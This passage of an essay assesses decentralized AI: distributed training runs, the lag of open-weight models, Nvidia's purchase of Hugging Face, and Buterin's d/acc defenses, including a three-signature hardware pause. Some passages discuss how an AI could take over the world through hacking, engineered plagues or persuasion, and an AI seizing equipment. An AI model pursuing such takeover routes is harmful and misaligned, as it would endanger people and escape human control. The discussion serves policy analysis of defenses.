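Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as much text. Two other distributed models scored much lower: INTELLECT-1 got 32.7 percent, and Consilience got 24.2 percent, about what random guessing would produce. Covenant-72B is therefore an advance for distributed training, but on this exam it is still more than two and a half years behind, since Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023.

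Covenant-72B is better evidence that many parties can build a model together than that they share power over it. Participants didn't need permission to join, and at least 70 took part during the run. But each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. No more than 20 could contribute to a round, and a validator chose whose work counted. Covenant AI made most of the important decisions, including the model's design and its training data. Participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service.

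Epoch AI found that the largest distributed training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. Epoch AI estimates that the fast growth could last three to six years, based partly on how much computing power other networks have attracted. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project of its kind, simulates proteins and at its peak could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a frontier run. A distributed network would have to attract resources on that scale. Bitcoin did so by paying miners, most of whom now work through a few pools.

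Companies that can afford a data center have little reason to train over the internet. Even Prime Intellect trained its later, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. The biggest companies may spread training over several sites, but mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) rightly distinguishes such runs from community training. In Buterin's terms, they would be architecturally decentralized but politically centralized, because one company would control the whole run.

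### Copies that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the best evidence that AI can spread despite its cost. Once a developer publishes a model, people can save copies, and neither the developer nor a government can recall them all. Anyone with a copy and a suitable machine can keep using the model after its developer closes, raises prices or withdraws it, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

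The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the older leader's. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models have roughly kept pace without catching up.

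The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch AI's average by that factor would give a lag of nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

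Open models can also be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, about the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

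But a saved copy doesn't improve, so the lag stays short only if somebody keeps publishing better models. Few companies publish models at this level. Epoch AI's index includes four from Chinese developers: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (which scored 151.6), Z.ai's GLM-5 (146.6), DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (145.8). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model, scored 140.8.

Any of these companies can publish one model and withhold the next. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online service. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B for download, but in April 2026 it made Muse Spark available only as an online service. Users can keep running the earlier models, but they can't make an equivalent of the new ones themselves. The averages that Lidin and colleagues report imply that Covenant-72B's main training took about 80 days. The same participants would need more than two and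 a half years for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's.

Open weights therefore protect users less than open-source software does if the original developers leave. Debian's users can take over an abandoned program because they have the code and can afford to change it. Users of an open-weight model can adapt it to new tasks fairly cheaply, but most could not repeat the original training. Having several competing developers gives users some protection, since the others would remain if one company withdrew.

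On-device AI depends on the same developers and must also fit in limited memory. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3-235B takes about 118 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card holds. At the same compression, Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, takes about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on such cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Anyone who accepts that delay can use AI without an internet connection, and no company can cut them off or read what they type.

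### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most people find and download open-weight models through Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million of them and has over 18 million registered developers. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company. Nvidia holds more than half of the market for graphics chips used in AI data centers, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The purchase would give one company a strong position in both chips and distribution, two columns of the table of decentralized AI.

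The sale needs regulators' approval and is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). Nvidia values Hugging Face at $11.9 billion and would add about $1 billion in shares to keep its staff (TechRadar, *'The planets aligned'*). The total is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue (Stanciuc, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, 2026), which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. At that price, Nvidia probably wants more than the site's current income.

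Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would accept models from every developer, support competing chips and cloud services, and never require Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has some reason to keep this promise, because free models encourage more people to buy chips. But it could favor itself without breaking the promise, for example by making models on the site run fastest on its own chips. Rival chipmakers, which use Hugging Face to test and promote their products, may now hesitate to rely on it.

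Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentrated power the biggest risk in AI, according to Lilly (2026) in *It's Official*. But in the summer of 2026, he approached Nvidia about a deal. He said that open-source AI needed more resources and greater scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. This is a familiar route to concentration, in which a service becomes so popular that its owners look for a richer company to support it.

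Owning Hugging Face would not give Nvidia control over models people have already downloaded. Developers can also publish the same files elsewhere, including over BitTorrent, and users can check that a copy is genuine by its fingerprint. Moving the audience is harder, because people need a way to find new models and many programs download from Hugging Face by default. Nvidia could influence which models people notice, and a government could press it to remove some. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Nvidia warned that government restrictions might harm the platform.

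Antitrust officials in the United States and Europe could make Huang's promises a condition of the sale. Otherwise, Nvidia could later change its policy, as Google did when it stopped exchanging messages with other chat servers.

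## What does the record imply for decentralized defense against AI threats?

In *d/acc*, Buterin considers how an AI could take over the world and matches each method with a defense. Cyber defense would counter hacking, biological defense would counter an engineered plague, and information defense would counter attempts to persuade people to trust the AI or distrust each other. In each field, some defenses are goods that keep working once people have them, and others are services that somebody has to keep updating. Similarly, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Nvidia does with Hugging Face, but depends on other people for a better one.

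| Field | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Code with a proof that it works as specified | Threat detection, patching |
| Biological | Air filters, a published vaccine recipe | Detection of new viruses |
| Information | Digital signatures that show who issued a document | Checks on new posts and images |

### Which defenses are likely to concentrate?

Services give their operators power over people who already depend on them, while goods give their makers power mainly over future sales. A company that dominates the market for air filters can raise its prices, but it can't turn off a filter it has already sold. If a company maintains the virus scanner on a million computers, it can change what those computers do with each update.

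Services are also more likely to become concentrated. Threat detection, like spam filtering, costs a small provider about as much to maintain as a large one, and larger detection services tend to see new attacks sooner. If an attack reaches computers in random order, a security company that protects a fraction s of them first sees it, on average, when it reaches computer number 1/s. That is the third or fourth computer for a company with 30 percent of the market and the hundredth for one with 1 percent.

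Customers therefore have good reason to choose the largest company, even if a smaller one has better engineers. Ten companies with 1 percent each could see the attack at about the tenth victim if they shared every report immediately. The largest company would gain least from joining them, so mandatory diffusion may be justified here.

### Filters, vaccines and the testers of 2042

The Corsi-Rosenthal box, an air cleaner that two American engineers designed in 2020, is a household fan taped to ordinary furnace filters. If ventilation replaces the air in a room once an hour and the box cleans five more roomfuls an hour, the level of airborne virus falls to about a sixth of what it would be with ventilation alone. The box protects the people in that room even if no other building has one. Its owner has to replace the filters, but any compatible brand will do.

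Buterin's 2042 story combines air filters with a service that updates people's virus testers. Suppose each patient would infect five other people without any protection, and filtering cuts this to 2.4. If 60 percent of people then stop passing the virus on because their testers warn them, each patient infects an average of 0.96 others (2.4 × 0.4), and the outbreak shrinks. If the update never arrives, the figure stays at 2.4 and the outbreak grows, though more slowly than it would without filters.

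A vaccine recipe is easy to copy, but using it takes a factory. Researchers in Texas developed a Covid vaccine called Corbevax, didn't patent it, and taught manufacturers in several countries to make it. India approved it in December 2021, about a year after other Covid vaccines reached the public, and one company, Biological E, made India's doses. Publishing the recipe spread some power, because no patent holder could block production. But the vaccine targeted the original strain of the virus, which newer variants had already displaced.

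Flu vaccines need updating so often that they are closer to a service than a product. Laboratories in more than 100 countries collect samples, a few reference centers compare them, and the World Health Organization recommends vaccine strains twice a year. Bluesky has a similar division of labor, since many people can store posts but few can afford to combine them.

### Proofs, patches and notes

The strongest cyber defense that works as a good is formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A small program can check the proof, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote it. But writing these proofs has taken a lot of work. Researchers in Australia spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification.

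AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. Nijkerk (2026), in *The Protocol*, reports Buterin's view that AI-assisted verification could make cryptocurrency much more secure. A company's closed model could write a proof that anyone could check on a laptop, so even a concentrated AI industry could produce defenses that don't make users depend on it. However, a proof covers only what is in the specification, and developers have to update the proof when they change the program.

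Most software has no such proof and depends on patches and threat detection. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start, and technicians had to repair them by hand. The fault affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers but caused worldwide disruption. Customers pay security companies for fast updates because new attacks also spread fast.

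In information defense, Buterin praises Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X. Its software selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. It models a rating as r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ, where μ is the overall average, iᵤ is the rater's general generosity, iₙ is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. A note generally needs an iₙ of about 0.4 to appear.

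Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and they belong to two camps, one with fᵤ = 1 and the other with fᵤ = −1. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the best fit is fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0, so the note stays hidden even if the first camp supplies 90 percent of the ratings. If both camps rate it 1, iₙ is 0.5 and the note appears. The real software makes further adjustments, but this is why a large one-sided group can't simply outvote everyone else.

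X publishes the code for Community Notes, and Meta used it as the starting point for its own version in 2025. But X still decides who may rate notes on its platform and whether to display them. Outsiders can recalculate the results and show that X has hidden a note, but they can't restore it.

### What does a lag of several months mean for cyber defense?

AI companies have begun to give selected defenders early access to their strongest models for security work. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak program, and Anthropic has done it with its Mythos models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Defenders outside the selected group may have to rely on open-weight models like these for their most advanced work.

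Suppose the length of the hacking task that a model can complete doubles every four months. A model four months behind the best one can then complete tasks half as long, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks less than a third as long. How much this gap matters to a defender depends partly on the attacker. A criminal who uses the same open-weight model as the defender has no advantage in tools, and a defender who runs it first can fix many of the flaws the criminal would have found. A government with its own closed model, or a thief who has stolen one, could find flaws that the open model misses.

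Outsiders also benefit when the selected defenders maintain software that everyone uses. If a browser's developers find and fix a flaw, the update protects people who would never qualify for early access. A hospital's custom scheduling program gets no such help unless someone in the selected group examines it.

Early access to a better model for finding flaws does little for outside organizations that take months to install the fixes. In March 2017, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly exploited for years without telling the company. In April, hackers published the agency's attack tool, which they had stolen. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A better model for finding flaws would not have helped those hospitals, because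 Microsoft had already patched the flaw.

Central institutions both helped and hurt the defense against WannaCry. The NSA left Windows users exposed by keeping a flaw secret, while Microsoft's update system protected those who used it. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher with no official role, then largely stopped the attack by registering a web address that the malicious software checked before it spread.

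There is a good argument for giving defenders the strongest models first, because if everyone received them on the same day, attackers could use them before defenders had time to repair anything. But the AI company then decides who counts as a defender, and it can withdraw access. Small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used programs are among those likely to miss out, and they may have no equal substitute for months. Early access is therefore a control point, though a temporary one as long as somebody keeps publishing better open-weight models.

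Giving only selected users access to a model would concentrate less power if the results were made public. People can use a published fix or check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

### Where the comparison with open networks breaks down

Money and social networks become more useful as more people join them, which helps the largest ones grow. An air filter works just as well if nobody else buys the same brand, so the record of email and blockchains probably overstates the pressure on defensive goods to concentrate. But the record may understate the danger to defensive services, because its failures were mostly recoverable. Developers repaired Bitcoin's split ledger within hours, and Steem's users started again on Hive, but deaths from a pandemic can't be undone.

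Irreversible failures also change how much decentralization helps. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that protection can depend on the best contribution, the total of all contributions, or the worst one. One good vaccine recipe can serve the whole world, but a flood wall holds back water only up to the height of its lowest section.

Decentralization can make a vaccine recipe easier to preserve, but it also makes a dangerous virus more likely to leak. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If each keeps a copy of the recipe and only one copy has to survive, the recipe is almost perfectly safe. If each stores the virus and any leak could start a pandemic, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent, compared with 1 percent if a single organization stored it.

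AI may leave little time to correct mistakes. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 percent. He also described a worst case in which a developer makes a sudden breakthrough and uses it to find further improvements before anyone else can catch up. The campaign to diversify Ethereum's software took years, and no campaign like it could keep pace with a developer advancing that quickly.

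### A pause that needs three signatures

Buterin accepts a form of central control if powerful AI arrives before d/acc's defenses are ready. Critics concerned with AI safety had told him this might happen within a few years. His first response in *d/acc* is legal liability for the harm AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.

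Epoch AI found that frontier training runs grew fivefold a year. At that rate, if the runs shrank in proportion to the cut, a 90 percent cut would set their size back about 1.4 years, and a 99 percent cut about 2.9 years.

Under Buterin's proposal, industrial AI machines would contain a secure chip that lets them keep running only if three major international bodies all sign an authorization each week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers couldn't stop one country's computers and leave another's running. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI disaster, and he wants a rule that is hard to waive for them. The scheme would not cover consumer devices, and he expects the inconvenience of a weekly connection to discourage anyone from extending it to them.

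Because the machines need all three signatures, any one body can stop them by refusing to sign, so the Nakamoto coefficient for a shutdown is 1. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body has an independent 99.9 percent chance of signing on time in any given week, the chance that at least one misses a week during the year is about 14 percent. Signing several weeks in advance would reduce this risk, but a deliberate pause would then take longer to start.

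A signer could also threaten to stop the world's AI unless it got something in return. Still, the proposal gives the signers much less power than a licensing authority would have. They couldn't see what anyone was computing or approve one company's model over another's.

A pause would also weaken some defenses, because selected defenders would lose most of the data center computing that runs their best models, while both attackers and defenders could keep using smaller models at home. Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. The value of the pause therefore depends on whether people use it to install filters, repair software and prepare vaccine factories.

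### Would faster progress spread power by itself?

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the best-known advocate of e/acc, opposes slowing down. He debated Buterin in March 2026 on an a16z crypto podcast, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (Beff Jezos is Verdon's online pseudonym). *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a news summary that mixes Verdon's arguments with its own commentary, attributes two main claims to him: that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or system design can concentrate it, and that developers who slow down to build safeguards may fall behind less scrupulous ones.

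Verdon had earlier discussed a possible "Second Amendment for AI", an analogy with the American right to own weapons, in Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He also cofounded Extropic, which is developing a new kind of AI chip, so faster progress would probably help his business.

Some of the record supports Verdon. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, and OpenSea quickly lost its near-monopoly when a competitor appeared. But competition among Ethereum's block builders left two of them with most of the market. Spreading AI also gives more people the ability to attack. If everyone has weapons, the threat of retaliation may restrain a government, but it does little to deter an anonymous hacker or a person willing to die. Verdon's position is strongest if defenders can adapt as fast as attackers.

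According to the news summary, blockchain projects don't change who makes AI chips or owns the largest data centers, and token votes can take weeks while AI keeps advancing. These are serious objections to a defensive service that relies on a DAO, but an air filter or verified program doesn't need a vote during an emergency.

According to Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate that it would be safer for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in eight years than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. He also doubted that humanity can choose the slower path. If governments can't agree on a pause, his d/acc program will need to have its defenses ready on a schedule that AI companies set.

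### How much should a center do?

Alex Chalmers argues for decentralization within limits in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. He criticizes activists who want communities to build their own small AI systems to replace those from large companies. He writes that these activists rarely define the community or explain how to stop the people who attend meetings from taking over. Somebody would also have to pay for computers, set common standards and settle disputes. Low turnout in DAOs, where a few large holders often decide the vote, supports his concern about a few people taking control.

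Chalmers prefers the approach of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who used a resource made its rules and noticed violations as they worked. Overlapping checks also kept a single failure from spreading. In Valencia, associations of farmers divide the water within each canal, and a court that has met on Thursdays for at least five centuries settles disputes between them.

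He would likewise leave most decisions about the use of AI to groups with practical knowledge. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge more when doctors ignored professional standards. An AI company would then have to satisfy many institutions, so capturing one regulator wouldn't be enough. He would make governments responsible for securing frontier model weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, acting together where necessary. He concedes that none of this would end the concentration of AI production in a few companies.

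This division makes sense if failures differ in how far they spread. A hospital that chooses a poor diagnostic tool mostly harms its own patients, but stolen weights or an escaped virus can harm people anywhere. One of the essay's readers objects that Ostrom's communities wanted to preserve the resource they governed, whereas taxi drivers might call a self-driving car unsafe to save their jobs. Professional bodies would therefore need outside checks.

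Smallpox eradication is a strong example for supporters of central defense. From 1967 the World Health Organization coordinated an intensified campaign that ended natural transmission within about ten years. National health workers carried out most of it, using a freeze-dried vaccine that survived heat and a forked needle that was easy to use. But somebody had to track outbreaks across borders, because one neglected region could have reinfected the rest. A public agency can also answer to courts and elected officials, while it is often unclear who is responsible when a volunteer network fails.

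That argument depends on whether outsiders can see what the agency does. Because the National Security Agency kept the Windows flaw secret, most people could not judge its decision until after the damage. Buterin also rejects more extreme proposals, such as a hypothetical "freedom tag" that would record everyone continuously for machines to analyze. He is wary of Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should gain a decisive lead in AI and then make China accept limits. That plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. He prefers limits that apply equally to everyone, as the hardware pause would.

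### Questions for any proposed defense

Whoever proposes a defense should be able to say who updates it, who can switch it off, what leaving costs and who pays.

| Defense | Who updates it? | Who can switch it off? | What does leaving cost? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air filter | Nobody, but the owner replaces worn parts | The owner | The price of another filter | The owner |
| Verified program | Developers, who also update the proof | The user | The work of moving to another program | Often a company, government or donor |
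| Threat detection | The security company | The security company | New software and possibly lost records | Subscribers |
| Community Notes | Volunteers write notes and X maintains the software | X | Contact with people on X | X, with unpaid help |
| Early access to a closed AI model | The AI company | The AI company | Several months of capability | The AI company or the defender |

One practical test is to disconnect a defense from its supplier for a month and see what still works. A well-designed air tester would still detect known viruses. It would also accept updates from several laboratories, so its owner could switch if one closed or became untrustworthy.

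Customers who leave a supplier can lose records as well as money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) proposes that people be able to take their accumulated context from one AI provider to another, as phone customers take their numbers. A hospital that changed security companies would need its records of past attacks and the settings that prevent false alarms. Phone number portability got customers better terms but did not prevent mergers, so a right to leave would not guarantee that many suppliers survived.

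Defenses that anyone can copy are harder to fund. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to pay for security. But small organizations might respond by moving everything to a large cloud company, as many did with email.

He proposes "deep funding" for open projects without customers. Jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models estimate the rest. The models that best match the jurors' answers determine how the money is divided. Quadratic funding tends to reward projects the public already knows, and he wants deep funding to reach the obscure programs that other software depends on.

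xz, a compression program used throughout the Linux world, was one of those obscure programs, and an overworked volunteer had long maintained it. An attacker spent more than two years contributing useful work to gain his trust, then planted a hidden entry point in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and found the cause before most systems had installed the new version.
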